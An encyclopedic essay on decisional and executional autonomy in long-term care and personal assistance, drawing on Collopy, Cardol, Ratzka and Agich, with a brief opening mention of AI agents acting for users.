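# Decisional and executional autonomy in assistance relationships

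## The distinction between deciding and doing

Decisional autonomy and executional autonomy are terms from the ethics of long-term care, the continuing help with daily activities that people receive at home or in an institution. Decisional autonomy means deciding for oneself what will happen, without outside control. Executional autonomy means being able to carry out one's own decisions. Writers on ageing, disability and rehabilitation use the terms to describe people who can no longer do much for themselves but still know what they want done. From this distinction, they argue that a person who needs help keeps full decisional autonomy when an assistant does the task. People now divide work in a similar way with AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a user's goal. This raises the question of whether the claim also applies to a user who decides while an agent acts.

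Getting dressed illustrates the distinction. For example, a woman with rheumatism may be unable to fasten a button or lift an arm above her head, so an assistant dresses her every morning at half past eight, the time she has set. She asks for the grey trousers and the blue cardigan. She wants her stockings on before she leaves the bed, because her ankles swell once she stands, and she wants her stiffer arm to go into its sleeve first. She has chosen the clothes, the time and the order, so her decisional autonomy over dressing looks intact, but her executional autonomy is close to nil, since without the assistant she would stay in her nightdress.

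Both terms apply to particular tasks, and one person's executional autonomy can differ a good deal from task to task. *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes* (Van Loon, Janssen and colleagues, 2023) describes an 83-year-old Dutch resident whom a stroke had left paralysed on one side and unable to say words. She needed help with daily activities, but after the nurses had finished her morning care, she wheeled herself to the bedside table, put on jewellery, lipstick and blusher with one hand, and picked one of her three perfumes.

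Neither everyday nor professional speech separates the two kinds of autonomy so neatly. In *Concept of older person autonomy*, a study of how specialist nurses understand the word, one nurse called people autonomous if they could handle daily situations without help from others. By that standard, the woman with rheumatism has lost her autonomy over dressing, whatever she asks for. Another nurse described autonomy as being able to decide for oneself, and by that standard the woman has kept hers. A nurse who holds the first view may well choose her clothes for her to save time, seeing no autonomy there to protect, while a nurse who holds the second would ask her what she wants to wear.

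### Collopy's six polarities

The ethicist Bart Collopy argued that conflicts over autonomy in long-term care can begin with the concept itself, when the people involved have not recognised the basic distinctions it covers. His paper, *Autonomy in Long Term Care: Some Crucial Distinctions*, appeared in a June 1988 supplement of *The Gerontologist*, following an overview of the subject by Hofland (1988), *Autonomy in long term care*. For example, a therapist and a daughter may both insist that they are defending an old woman's autonomy, and neither is exactly wrong about what autonomy is. The therapist means that she should do up her own buttons, even if it is a struggle, and the daughter means that she should wear what she likes and be downstairs by nine.

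Collopy's remedy was to lay out six polarities, pairs of contrasting ways in which a person can have or lack autonomy. He used case studies to show how each can cause ethical trouble in practice, and he added a series of questions for theory, practice and research. The dressing case, with some variations, can illustrate all six:

- Decisional and executional: making a decision, as against carrying it out. The woman chooses the cardigan and cannot put it on.
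- Direct and delegated: exercising one's authority in person, or entrusting it to somebody else, as she would if she told her daughter to pick the clothes from now on.
- Competent and incapacitated: whether she is mentally able to make the choice. A request for a summer dress in January means one thing from a woman who knows the month and another from a woman who does not.
- Authentic and inauthentic: whether the choice fits her character, history and values. If she has dressed with care all her life and asks one week to stay in a stained nightdress, those who know her will wonder what has happened.
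- Immediate and long-range: freedom now against freedom later. Letting the assistant do the buttons saves the morning, while practising them might save some use of the fingers.
- Negative and positive: freedom from interference, as against having the help without which a choice comes to nothing. An assistant who never contradicts her and never turns up respects only her negative autonomy.

Collopy's decisional autonomy lies in making decisions, and his executional autonomy in carrying them out. Others draw similar distinctions. Maitland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, notes that health care ethics commonly divides autonomy into agency, the freedom to choose one option over another, and action, the freedom to do what one has chosen. The introduction to *Living with Uncertainty*, a study of older people in Sweden, uses the ethicist Sandman's division of autonomy into self-determination,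 freedom, desire fulfilment and independence. Self-determination means deciding in accordance with one's own will, and independence means carrying decisions out. The woman in the dressing case has agency without much action in the first scheme, and self-determination without much independence in the second.

Later researchers have used some of the six pairs more than others. Van Loon and colleagues list five of Collopy's terms (delegated, decisional, executional, direct and authentic) and observe that research in nursing homes has mostly studied the decisional and executional ones. Some labels have also changed meaning slightly. *Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care* defines positive autonomy as the freedom to execute decisions and negative autonomy as the freedom to decline or withdraw from an action, such as by refusing a shower. In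 their call for conference papers, *Autonomy in long-term care*, Giraud and Och still treat the late-1980s scheme as pioneering, and they apply its dimensions to the people who give care as well as to those who receive it. That extension matters in the dressing case because the assistant has to avoid hurting their own back and reach other clients by ten, and probably has an opinion on whether the cardigan is warm enough.

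### Handing over a task and handing over a choice

Collopy's contrast between direct and delegated autonomy is different from his contrast between deciding and doing, though the two are easy to confuse because an assistant appears in both. The woman delegates execution when she tells the assistant to put her stiffer arm into the cardigan first, and she delegates a decision when she tells her daughter to choose her clothes. The assistant has an instruction to follow, but the daughter has at most a general one and must work out what her mother would like.

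Van Loon and colleagues recorded residents handing over both decisions and the carrying out of decisions in two Dutch nursing homes, where one of the researchers spent about three hours on average alongside each of 17 residents. A 77-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease decided which old friends to call, and her daughter-in-law dialled the telephone for her. A 93-year-old woman with a muscle disease left the choice of her clothes to her daughter, who came every day. "I never have to ask," she told the researcher, and she still had new blouses from Christmas that she had not worn. In some families the relative also laid the next day's clothes on a chair so that the nurse would know what to put on the resident. A resident could thus delegate both the choice of clothes and the dressing without saying anything.

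The researchers group all of this under one heading, transferring autonomy to others, and describe it as a way of compensating for what residents can no longer do. That is reasonable for their purpose, since they wanted to know how residents get by, but it hides a difference that matters for the claim about decisional autonomy. The woman on the telephone made each decision herself, whereas the woman in the blouse decided once to leave the matter to her daughter and made no decisions about blouses after that.

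In Collopy's scheme, the second woman's delegated autonomy over her clothes is still a form of autonomy. That seems reasonable, since she trusts her daughter and could presumably take the choice back tomorrow by asking for the green blouse. Residents who had made such arrangements explained that their relatives knew their preferences. Her situation would be quite different if she could not take the choice back, or had never handed it over. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, a review of earlier studies, describes residents who reported that professionals decided what clothes they wore, when they rested and when they had a shower or bath. In both cases an observer would see someone else choosing the resident's blouse, and could not tell from that alone whether the resident had authorised it.

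Some of the reports in that review do not fit clearly into either category. Certain residents thought that professionals should decide because professionals knew what was best, even when they acted against the resident's will. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether these residents were delegating the decision or had simply resigned themselves, and the residents may not have known either.

### The 2002 definitions in rehabilitation

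In *On autonomy and participation in rehabilitation*, Cardol, de Jong and Ward (2002) brought the distinction into rehabilitation medicine in the form that many later researchers use. They reviewed the field's literature together with theory from ethics and the social sciences, and called the distinction crucial. They defined decisional autonomy as "the ability to make decisions without external restraint" and executional autonomy as "the ability to act as one wishes".

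Rehabilitation particularly needed the distinction between deciding and doing. The field aims to help people do things again, so its professionals easily come to treat autonomy as a measure of physical function. Cardol and colleagues objected that the liberal-individualist account of autonomy puts too much weight on physical independence and too little on the fact that all people, disabled or not, depend on one another. They wanted to combine the principle of respect for autonomy with an ethic of care, which starts from attention to a particular person's needs and relationships. In practice, this meant being attentive and offering as many opportunities for informed choice as possible. Replying to commentaries in the same issue, they accepted that little of what they had said was entirely new. The paper also had a practical purpose, as it corresponds to the opening chapter of Cardol's (2001)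 doctoral thesis, *Beyond disability. Assessing participation and autonomy in medical rehabilitation*, whose later chapters develop a questionnaire on participation and autonomy.

The older usage persisted. In *Supporting, Promoting, Respecting and Advocating*, Blackburn, Durocher and colleagues (2018) found 63 articles on patient autonomy in rehabilitation published between 1987 and 2016. Only 16 were empirical studies, 17 were case studies and 30 were theoretical. They conclude that bioethics has emphasised self-governance and treatment decisions, while rehabilitation discusses decisional autonomy but also uses "autonomy" to mean functional independence.

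In Collopy's contrast, execution means carrying out a decision that somebody has already made. The 2002 definitions by Cardol and colleagues tie it to a wish instead, and people often act on wishes without deciding anything, as in much of dressing. Maitland reports a related point from the philosopher George Agich, who separates "ideal" autonomy, the weighing of clear alternatives, from "actual" autonomy, which shows in habit and disposition without much reflection. A woman who has always put her left stocking on first has probably never decided to. An assistant who starts with the right foot goes against the way she does things, but not against any decision of hers. The 2002 wording covers that loss more easily than Collopy's does.

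The settings also differ. Collopy wrote about long-term care, where many residents will not recover lost function, and he presented the contrast between deciding and doing alongside five others. Cardol and colleagues wrote for professionals whose patients may regain some function, and they proposed that the ultimate aim of rehabilitation is autonomy as the basis for taking part in social life. A therapist might therefore restore a patient's executional autonomy, while in long-term care other people more often have to make up for its loss.

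Neither version fully settles whether help restores executional autonomy or only substitutes for it. If acting as one wishes includes getting the cardigan on through an assistant, then the woman with rheumatism has some executional autonomy as long as the assistant comes. Maitland leans toward this reading when she writes of social workers and nurses who help clients maintain executional autonomy so that they can stay at home, for example by dealing with groceries. Van Loon and colleagues describe autonomy as the capacity to affect one's surroundings irrespective of executional autonomy, which treats execution as something people do with their own bodies. This bodily reading is more useful for the claim about assistance because it keeps in view that the woman cannot dress herself and somebody else does it. Executive autonomy, a later and partly mental notion, is distinct from executional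 autonomy and covers planning and carrying out a decision over time, as in *Autonomies in Interaction*.

### What "full decisional autonomy" can mean

Whether a person keeps full decisional autonomy when an assistant does the task depends heavily on what "full" means. It can mean that she has the right to decide, that she has the capacity to decide, or that her decision takes effect.

The right to decide is authority over a choice. The woman is entitled to choose what she wears, and anyone who overrides her wrongs her, even if the brown trousers are warmer. The capacity to decide is the mental ability to understand the options, form a preference and express it. *Decisional capacity* (2013), a guest editorial in *International Psychogeriatrics*, defines capacity as the ability to make one's own decisions and describes a tradition of treating it as all or nothing, in which only people who have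 it are granted autonomy. In that tradition the right follows from the capacity, which helps explain why writers often switch between the two. A decision is effective if it determines what happens, as when she chooses the grey trousers and those are the ones put on her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy comes close to this idea when it describes political autonomy as having one's decisions "respected, honored, and heeded", although a nurse can in some sense respect a decision without heeding it.

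The meaning of the claim depends on which of these a writer has in mind. If "full" refers to capacity, the claim is modest, since neither rheumatism in the shoulders nor the arrival of an assistant affects the mind. If it refers to the right, the claim is a moral or legal one, and no observation of what happens on a given morning could refute it, because people can violate a right without abolishing it. The claim predicts something about what the woman will be wearing at nine o'clock only if "full" refers to effective decision. Cardol and colleagues' definition of decisional autonomy does not settle the matter, because it includes an ability and the absence of external restraint but leaves open whether the decision has any result. Read literally, it implies that a woman who freely decides on the grey trousers has made her decision without restraint, even if the assistant then pulls on the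 brown ones.

Small changes to the dressing case show that the right to decide, the capacity to decide and the decision's effect can be separated. If the woman's mind and standing stay the same but a hurried assistant takes whatever lies on top of the drawer, she keeps the right and the capacity, but her decision has no effect. Van Loon and colleagues observed a very similar case. The units they studied offered residents a choice of when, where and how morning care took place, though showers were available only a few times a week. One Friday a nurse woke a 93-year-old resident for her shower. The resident said that she was not feeling well, did not want a shower and would like to stay in bed. The nurse answered that otherwise it would be too late, which the resident would not like either, then took away the blankets and tried to put on her slippers. The resident kicked one off, the nurse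 put it on anyway, and the resident kicked it off again. The researchers thought the nurse was following her own agenda and trying to convince the resident that she wanted the same thing.

The woman can lose the right to decide while she still has the capacity, even without a formal judgment. Maitland quotes Collopy's warning that people around an elderly person may take "physical frailty as cognitive frailty". If the woman needs help with her buttons and answers slowly, the assistant may soon start asking her daughter which cardigan to use. Residents who cannot speak are especially at risk. The researcher found the woman with the three perfumes very clear without words, but a hurried stranger might not have understood her.

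The reverse also occurs. A woman with moderate dementia may believe each January morning that it is July and ask for a cotton dress. If no court or doctor has taken the decision away from her, she arguably still has the right to make it, though her capacity to make this particular choice is in doubt. On the all-or-nothing view that the editorial describes, she should have both the right and the capacity, or neither. If her assistant finds the dress and puts a thick jumper over it, her decision is also largely effective, even when her family has doubts about her right and capacity to make it.

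That sort of effectiveness depends on who is on duty. The woman with rheumatism may get the grey trousers on Monday, because Monday's assistant listens, and the brown ones on Tuesday. Its boundary is also awkward to draw, because nobody can always wear what they choose. The blue cardigan may be in the wash, which would also have limited her when she dressed herself. But if she wants to get up at five and the assistant's round begins at half past seven, she waits in bed for two and a half hours, which she would not have done when she could use her hands.

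## The argument that control survives when someone else does the task

Campaigners for independent living would blame the woman's two and a half hours in bed on the assistant's timetable, not on her hands. If an assistant came when she asked, she could be up at five. Cases like hers led disabled campaigners to redefine independence as control over one's life rather than the ability to manage without help. The claim that a person who needs help keeps full decisional autonomy expresses much the same idea in the terms of care ethics.

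### Independence as control

Personal assistance, meaning help under the disabled person's own direction, grew out of disabled people's attempts to escape a care system they found confining and oppressive (Mladenov, Elder-Woodward and colleagues, 2022, *Comparison between personal assistance and home care work*). McDonald and Oxford, in *History of Independent Living*, credit the American researcher Gerben DeJong with proposing a corresponding theory in 1979, which held that the deficiency lay in society and not in the disabled individual. In *Independent Living as a state of mind*, DeJong wrote that disabled people wanted American society to view them as "self-directed individuals" and not as passive victims who constantly need professionals. "Self-directed" refers to who gives the directions, so a person who cannot raise her arms can direct herself in this sense if somebody follows her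 directions.

NCIL, the National Council on Independent Living in the United States, contrasts an older and a newer way of thinking. In the older one, a professional is in control and the client should do as much self-care as possible. In the newer one, the problem is dependence on professionals, relatives and others, and the remedies include control by the disabled consumer. Taken literally, the newer view would make personal assistance part of the problem, because the woman with rheumatism depends on her assistant every morning. The view is consistent only if "dependence" means living by other people's decisions and does not include needing their physical help.

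The economist Adolf Ratzka, who had used personal assistants since polio disabled him in 1961, wrote in *Independent Living and Our Organizations* (1997) that "Independent Living does not mean that we want to do everything by ourselves". He demanded "the same choices and control" that non-disabled siblings, neighbours and friends take for granted. By this standard, having to wait for the assistant's round reduces the woman's control, because her neighbours get up when they like, but having a cardigan in the wash does not.

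He turned the standard into a test in the Independent Living Institute's *Towards an operational definition of Personal Assistance*. Assistance is "personal" only if the user decides who works, on which tasks, when, where and how. The user must therefore be able to recruit, train, schedule, supervise and, if necessary, fire assistants. He also attacked the rival idea, which he associated with rehabilitation, that independence means doing as much as possible oneself. Some people, he wrote, spent the whole morning washing and dressing without help and the rest of the day recovering. They were proud of being independent but had no time or energy left for a job or politics. He argued that a factory owner who tried to do everything himself would soon be exhausted or out of business. He added that overexertion can wear out muscles and nerves, though he named no study. A therapist could reply that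 fingers stiffen without use, but his point about time would still hold.

In Britain, Simon Brisenden wrote in 1986 that disabled people wanted to participate as equal members of society, with "a life to lead". This was more a demand for standing than a definition of independence. *Capability, Care, and Personal Assistance* (Anderson, 2021) summarises the social model of disability, to which the sociologist Michael Oliver contributed, with reference to his 1983 work. On this model, people have impairments, but physical, attitudinal and organisational barriers disable them. The woman's stiff shoulders are an impairment, and a round that never reaches her before half past seven is a barrier. Oliver's distinction gives a reason to locate her loss of control outside her body, as Ratzka's definition requires.

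Older people may not share the definition of independence that disabled campaigners developed for their own purposes. The interview study *Participation, autonomy and control are shared concepts within older people's interpretations* indicates at least some overlap. It started from the premise that support for older people has mostly pursued goals such as maintaining function and remaining at home, which may not be what matters to them. The people interviewed understood independence to include participation as well as autonomy and control.

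### The argument in steps

The argument behind these definitions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The autonomy that others ought to respect is a person's authority over her own life.
2. A person exercises this authority by deciding what is to happen.
3. An assistant who does a task on the person's instruction does not change whose decision it is.
4. Therefore, losing the ability to do a task leaves a person's decisional autonomy whole.

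The conclusion claims slightly more than the premises support. The premises describe a person whose assistant follows her instructions. A woman with rheumatism who has no assistant can decide to wear the grey trousers but be unable to put them on. The conclusion should therefore be that losing the ability to do a task leaves decisional autonomy intact if someone does the task as the person instructs. That condition is the main difficulty, at least if "intact" means that the person's decisions take effect.

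Some feminist philosophers object to treating authority over one's own life as the thing to respect. Anderson reports the view of Eva Kittay, who wrote about her daughter Sesha, a woman with profound intellectual and physical disabilities. Kittay admired independent living as an aim for many other disabled people, but for Sesha she ranked it below living as full and rich a life as her capacities permit. Sesha's case limits the argument to people who can direct their own assistance, perhaps with support, but does not refute it for them. Mladenov and colleagues would extend the argument somewhat, since they expect users with intellectual or psychosocial impairments to have support with decision-making. But a person must still form and communicate some preference to instruct an assistant, and not everyone can.

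The argument also has to assume that people exercise authority only by deciding. If they exercise part of it by doing things themselves, they lose that part when they can no longer do those things. An opponent could say that a woman makes many small choices with her hands while getting dressed, and that no instruction covers them all. The argument works only if the decisions that matter are ones she can express to somebody else.

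### Acting through another person

The premise about instruction raises the question of when something done by someone acting for me counts as something I do. Philosophers discuss this as a problem of proxy agency, or acting through another person.

Suppose that a tenant dictates a letter refusing a rent increase, and a typist types and posts it. The tenant has refused the increase, because he chose what the letter would say and the typist typed those words because he had chosen them. If the typist softens "I refuse" to "I would prefer not to", the landlord gets a message that the tenant did not decide to send. But if the tenant reads the typed page and signs it anyway, he adopts the change. Having to sign the letter gives him a chance to check the work before it takes effect. The woman with rheumatism has that chance when she sees the trousers in the assistant's hands, but not when the assistant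 pulls on the wrong arm.

A lawyer's signature is a harder case. A client in hospital wants to sell her flat, so she sets the price and her lawyer signs the contract. She has still sold her flat. Suppose instead that she had only told him to get the best price he could, and he chose the buyer and agreed the price. She would still be the seller, and the contract would bind her as firmly as if she had made both choices herself. In many legal systems, it can bind her even if he accepts less than a minimum she had set, when the buyer had good reason to think he was acting within his authority.

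So the lawyer's act can count as the client's because she authorised him, even if he made the decision or went against hers. The sale is hers in every version, but she decides the price only when he keeps to the figure she gave him. Proxy agency is therefore not enough to establish the premise about instruction, because authorisation makes the act hers whether she delegates the decision or only its execution, while the premise concerns whose decision it was. For the decision to be the client's, the agent must take the content of the act from her instruction, as the typist does.

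In another respect, the premise requires less than proxy agency. Some acts cannot be done through someone else. If the woman sends her assistant up a hill to photograph the view, she has not climbed the hill, even though she decided that someone should climb it. Dressing may be similar. A supporter of the argument can concede that the woman does not dress herself through the assistant and still hold that she decides what she wears. She may have lost something, especially if she used to enjoy choosing a scarf and tying it, but the loss would be one of executional autonomy.

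In the Independent Living Institute text, Ratzka compares people who use assistance to people who take their cars to a mechanic because they lack the time or the knowledge to repair them. A driver who is short of time and asks for new brake pads delegates execution. A driver who knows nothing about cars asks the mechanic to find and fix the problem, which leaves most of the decisions to the mechanic. The woman with rheumatism resembles the first driver, since she understands her own joints and routine better than a new assistant could. The comparison is much less reassuring about control when the helper is the one who understands the task.

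The argument also depends on whose instructions the assistant follows. A home care worker who arrives at ten to nine, washes the client and leaves after half an hour may be faithfully following her agency's instructions. By the argument's reasoning, she then preserves the agency's control, whatever the client would have preferred.

### What the user needs in order to decide

The woman with rheumatism needs the authority to instruct her assistant, which means that the assistant must treat what she says as final and not weigh it against other people's orders. *Independent Living and Attendant care in Sweden* (Ratzka, 1986) described municipal services in which the city administration and the labour unions negotiated rules on matters such as the height of the bed, and users had no part in the decisions. Some such rules are reasonable, because a low bed can injure the person bending over it,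 and a user's authority over her own life does not entitle her to put an assistant at risk of injury. But the user needs the last word on what she wears, when she gets up and who sees her undressed. One woman told a Swedish conference that since moving into cluster housing, where disabled tenants share a staff, she no longer had control over "which men enter my bedroom".

Her instructions must also take effect in time. If the typist posts the tenant's refusal after the deadline, the rent may go up whatever the letter says. The Independent Living Institute's *Perspectives on personal assistance, Sweden, 2012* describes a woman in cluster housing who lost two working days in one week in 1986. Many of the staff were absent, and her new assistant did not know her morning routine, so she was still in bed when the transport service driver knocked. The driver could not wait, and users had to order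 rides at least two days ahead, so she had to take sick leave or holiday. Nobody had overruled her decision to go to work, and the new assistant presumably wanted her to get there.

How long a task takes depends heavily on how well the assistant knows the work. Ratzka describes a morning routine that takes three hours with a trained worker and one or two hours more with a new one, because the user has to teach it while lying in bed. One user in Stockholm had 67 different workers in one month. With that much turnover, the user spends much of her time repeating instructions and may well settle for a routine that is easier to explain than the one she wants.

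People also have to be able to give instructions without being punished for it. Ratzka reports that Swedish users often hesitated to say which workers they preferred, because social workers discouraged attachments between users and staff, and users feared that if they named a favourite, the office would send somebody else. When users kept these decisions to themselves, the office could easily mistake their silence for satisfaction. Other penalties, such as an assistant's bad mood or rough combing, are hard to prove. If the woman expects her assistant to sigh every time she mentions her stockings, she may stop mentioning them, and the assistant can then truthfully report that she never asks.

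An assistant cannot easily ignore instructions from someone who has the power to replace her. The woman can remind an assistant who forgets the stockings once, but if the assistant ignores them every morning, the woman needs to be able to find someone else. That power is often weak in practice. A woman who dismisses her only assistant on Friday may spend Saturday in bed, and she cannot easily dismiss a daughter who helps her. The Independent Living Institute text also says that users cannot demand the same competence and punctuality from volunteers as from assistants on competitive wages, or feel fully in charge of people who have no proper contract. Anderson's disabled interviewees often experienced unpaid help from family and friends as dependence, but regarded paid help as assistance to be independent.

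A person's decision about her care takes effect if she has the authority to make it and her helper carries it out on time. To rely on this, she must also be able to complain without penalty and to go elsewhere. A supporter of family care might object that being able to replace a helper cannot be a condition for deciding, since a devoted daughter may do exactly what her mother asks for years. The mother's decisions do take effect, but only because the daughter is willing, and the mother has no recourse if that changes. Republican political philosophers make a similar point about the slave of a kind master, who is free from interference only as long as the kindness lasts.

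Mladenov and colleagues compare personal assistance with home care on many of these points. In their account, the user of personal assistance tells the assistant what to do, how and when, and the assistant is accountable to the user. In home care, the agency decides what is done, when, how and by whom, and may consider the client's preferences but does not have to follow them. An assistant might work four hours one day and eight the next as the user's needs change, whereas home care workers have fixed hours. The user recruits and manages the assistants, and only the user may arrange a substitute, while an agency can send any available worker.

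The table that sets this out has no entry for dismissal, though an employer would normally have that power. It also has no entry for penalties, which remain a risk because a user can pay an assistant's wages and still be nervous of her temper. As an employer, the user also has to handle tax, insurance, employer contributions, training and schedules, which requires executive autonomy, the ability to plan and carry things through. Social services professionals in Sweden doubted that many disabled people could manage this, and some critics within disability organisations called the plans of the Stockholm cooperative STIL elitist. STIL's members replied that some people's inability or reluctance was no reason to stop the others. They offered training by other users, and a cooperative that could take over the administration for anyone who preferred that.

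The comparison is weak evidence that personal assistance protects control. Most of its writers belonged to independent-living organisations, and they defined personal assistance by the control it gives the user. They consider it a misuse of the term to call home care personal assistance, so by their definition a user whose assistants ignored her might not have been receiving personal assistance. They also acknowledge that real arrangements may differ from their descriptions and that some home care includes elements of personal assistance. The comparison is more useful as a list of things to look for in any arrangement, whatever its name.

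### One morning under each arrangement

Suppose the woman with rheumatism wants to catch the 9:10 bus on Thursday to have lunch with her sister. If she uses home care, the agency schedules her between two other clients, and a worker she has never met arrives at 8:50 to help her with washing, dressing and breakfast. She asks for the grey trousers and gets them. She starts to explain about her stockings, but the worker has already sat her on the edge of the bed. She misses the bus because she is still eating breakfast.

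With personal assistance, she tells her assistant on Wednesday to come at half past seven. The assistant, whom she recruited and trained last year, puts her stockings on for her before she gets up and guides her stiffer arm into the cardigan first. Then the assistant wraps the present and travels with her on the bus. The table lists who decided what. It follows Mladenov and colleagues, but treats the order of tasks separately from how they are done.

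| What someone has to settle | Home care | Personal assistance |
|---|---|---|
| The hour | The agency, which fits her into its round | The woman, within the hours that her funding covers |
| The helper | The agency, which sends an available worker | The woman, who recruits her assistants and arranges any substitute |
| The task | The agency or local authority, after assessing her needs | The woman, who can add the present and the bus journey |
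| The order | The agency's routine and the worker, unless the worker agrees to change it | The woman, who wants her stockings on before she gets up |
| The manner | The agency's rules and training, with her preferences as a possible consideration | The woman, who has shown the assistant how to move her arm |

The home care worker may be kind and do what the woman asks wherever she can. Letting the woman choose her trousers is no burden to the agency, but an earlier visit would disrupt the round, and a bus journey is outside the worker's duties. A home care client may therefore have a good deal of control over details and almost none over what determines her day. Someone who watched only the choice of trousers would see little difference between the two arrangements.

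Anderson describes a real morning in the home care of António, a 71-year-old man with severe rheumatism who lived alone in a Portuguese village. His main workers, Maria and Ana, came from a state-funded service and had four households to visit in the first two hours of the day. They washed and dressed him, made his breakfast and settled him in front of the television. They were fond of him and did his laundry more often than their institution allowed. But he wanted to go out, and the service did not let them take him, while going out alone was thought unsafe for him. One day he broke the lock on his door, and a neighbour found him wandering outside. Another worker then tied the door shut with string. António apparently cut it with a knife, which Maria and Ana hid. When they reminded him that he could not leave the house alone, he answered that he never left it accompanied either. They dropped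 the subject and dressed him for breakfast.

The study did not include people with cognitive impairments, so Anderson treats António's wish to go out as one that deserved an answer. There may have been reasons to worry about a man with severe rheumatism alone on a village road, but nobody with the power to arrange an outing took part in the conversation. Maria and Ana had almost no contact with their institution's administrators and could only report his case. António also had needs other than control. He was lonely and wanted the workers to have time to sit and talk, and a right to schedule their visits would not by itself have given him company.

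John, a partially sighted father in Austria, had nearly the opposite arrangement. His partner was blind, they had three young children, and both parents worked outside the home. Their province paid for assistance through a personal budget, and independent experts assessed the number of hours. The couple selected, trained and managed seven assistants, each on standby one day a week, and gave them about 50 rules. John said he would ideally have a machine do the job instead of a person. One assistant described the role as substituting for the eyes and perhaps the hand. Having seven assistants made it realistic for John to replace one, which it would not be for someone with a single helper.

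The two households differed in too many ways for the comparison to show what the arrangement itself achieved. John had a job, a partner and more money, and Anderson found that people with higher incomes could get around many obstacles. John's control also left his assistants with little job security. They worked on contracts of at most one month, which the couple could renew repeatedly. All but one were students who found this flexible, but someone trying to live on the wage might have found it alarming. In the 1980s, Swedish unions similarly argued that individual employers could easily exploit their assistants. STIL's members answered that assistants would gain the freedom to choose whom they worked for. Ratzka notes that more than a tenth of STIL's members were cluster-housing workers who hoped for better conditions. An assistant's freedom to leave also limits the user's control.

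Anderson also cites earlier research in which 97 per cent of service users thought they lived a self-determined life, while only 60 per cent of personal assistants agreed. She suggests that giving users a sense of self-determination is part of the assistants' job, and one assistant told the researchers that holding back was sometimes difficult. The percentages fit either of two explanations. Users may credit themselves with decisions that their assistants remember influencing, or the assistants may have been judging by the older standard, under which somebody who needs so much help cannot be running her own life.

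## Objections: the decisions made while doing

Suppose the woman with rheumatism asks her assistant to make her soup for lunch. She has made a decision and the assistant carries it out, but "make me soup" leaves most of the soup open. By the time she picks up her spoon, the assistant has settled:

- which soup it is, and whether it comes out of a tin;
- whether to use the carrots that are going soft or the leeks she bought for Sunday;
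- whether to peel the vegetables and how finely to chop them;
- whether to fry the onion first, and how brown to let it get;
- how much salt to add, and whether to taste before adding more;
- when the soup is done, and whether to blend it;
- how much to make, and what happens to the rest;
- how hot to serve it, where, and with what bread.

She could have asked in advance for leek soup made with the fresh leeks, but she could not have specified the salt, because the right amount depends on how the stock tastes, and nobody knows that until it is hot. When she still cooked, she would taste, add a little lemon and taste again, basing each addition on what she had just tasted. The argument for control assumes that deciding finishes before doing begins, but whoever is cooking makes some of the decisions at the stove.

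A supporter of the argument can answer that the woman may give instructions about the onion if she cares about it, and otherwise leave it to the assistant's usual way. The same is true of every item on the list, but giving instructions takes time. If each question takes twenty seconds to ask and answer, eight questions about the soup take under three minutes. If thirty tasks a day each raise eight questions, they take up 80 minutes of her day, and she has to stay within earshot. Ratzka defended assistance on the ground that it frees time and energy for a job or politics, and very detailed instruction uses that time up again.

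Directing an assistant also takes skill, and someone who knows how she likes her soup may still be bad at explaining it. A training module for people who employ assistants, from UConn UCEDD (2021), a disability centre at the University of Connecticut, describes communication as one of the most important parts of managing an assistant and one of the hardest to learn. The employer needs to know her own preferences and manner, understand how the employee communicates and learns, and be assertive when necessary.

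Written instructions help with tasks that come up every day. KDADS's *Personal Care*, state guidance in Kansas, has the assistant help with bathing, dressing and sleep schedules as the employer directs, and suggests specific entries for a job description that both accept. The woman then has to explain about her stockings only once. A written recipe would do the same for the soup, except for an instruction such as "season to taste", which leaves open whose taste is meant. The simplest solution in that case is for the assistant to bring her a spoonful to try.

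She may prefer to accept the default. If the assistant has cooked for her for a year, she knows roughly what "the usual way" produces and can change it, so leaving it alone is a decision of a sort. With a new assistant, she doesn't know what she is accepting. She may find out at the table that he thickens soup with flour, which she would have forbidden if she had known the question would come up. She can settle any item on the list, but she cannot practically settle all of them, and she will sometimes pick the wrong ones. The claim that she keeps full decisional autonomy is too strong if "full" covers every detail, though it may be good enough if it covers the details she cares about.

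An assistant's discretion can extend beyond the cooking. Community Living's *A balancing act* reports on research in which Joseph Webb and his colleagues observed personal assistants and the people with learning disabilities who employed them, looking at ordinary choices such as which way to walk home, what to have for dinner and when to go to bed. The assistants had to balance supporting, guiding and empowering their employers, and to judge when a task offered a chance to learn. An assistant who hands his employer the peeler because the practice would be good for her has made a decision about her that she did not ask him to make.

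### Habits and Agich's actual autonomy

No cook goes through a list like the one above. A woman who has made leek soup for forty years leaves some of the green in without deciding to. A supporter of the argument could say that she has lost no decisions here, since nobody ever decided these details. But Agich concludes that an ethics built around decisions overlooks most of how people govern their lives.

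In *Dependence and Autonomy in Old Age*, Agich (2003) traces the standard idea of autonomy to politics and law, where it protects citizens against interference. Acute medicine reinforced this idea because hospitals face separate, urgent choices. The idea brings with it notions of self-reliance, personal preference and self-assertion. The emphasis on preference puts choice at the centre of ethics, and Agich objects that choice is "undeniably important, but not all-important". People who focus on choice notice dramatic conflicts that they can express as rights, such as a refused treatment, and tend to overlook the daily encounters between an old person and her helpers. Agich wants a concept of autonomy that is "interstitial" to everyday life, meaning that it fits into the ordinary stretches between those conflicts. He calls this actual autonomy and studies it through people's experience of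 space, time, communication and feeling.

Ringstad (2016), in *Being an autonomous person with chronic disease*, briefly describes the same idea. Between decisions, people live more or less by habit, without weighing pros and cons. Illness interrupts the work, family life and friendships that those habits belonged to. Autonomy then means keeping control over daily life and, sooner or later, finding new answers to the question "Who am I?" Ringstad stresses Agich's interest in life stories. When old people tell their stories, they rearrange their memories to make sense of the present and reveal what they value. Others who know the story can help tell it.

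If Agich is right, more detailed instructions may make things worse. An assistant who asks "Skins on or off?" wants to respect the woman's wishes, but she may have had no wish about potato skins until he asked. With enough questions like this, she has to deliberate her way through a morning she used to get through without thinking. Answering them also doesn't let her do the work herself. According to *Patient autonomy, clinical decision making, and the Phenomenological reduction*, skilled bodily activity is part of a patient's practical identity, and she can enact her values through it. If the woman used to chop vegetables to the radio and feed whoever turned up, soup made exactly to her specification gives her a meal but doesn't restore the activity of cooking for others.

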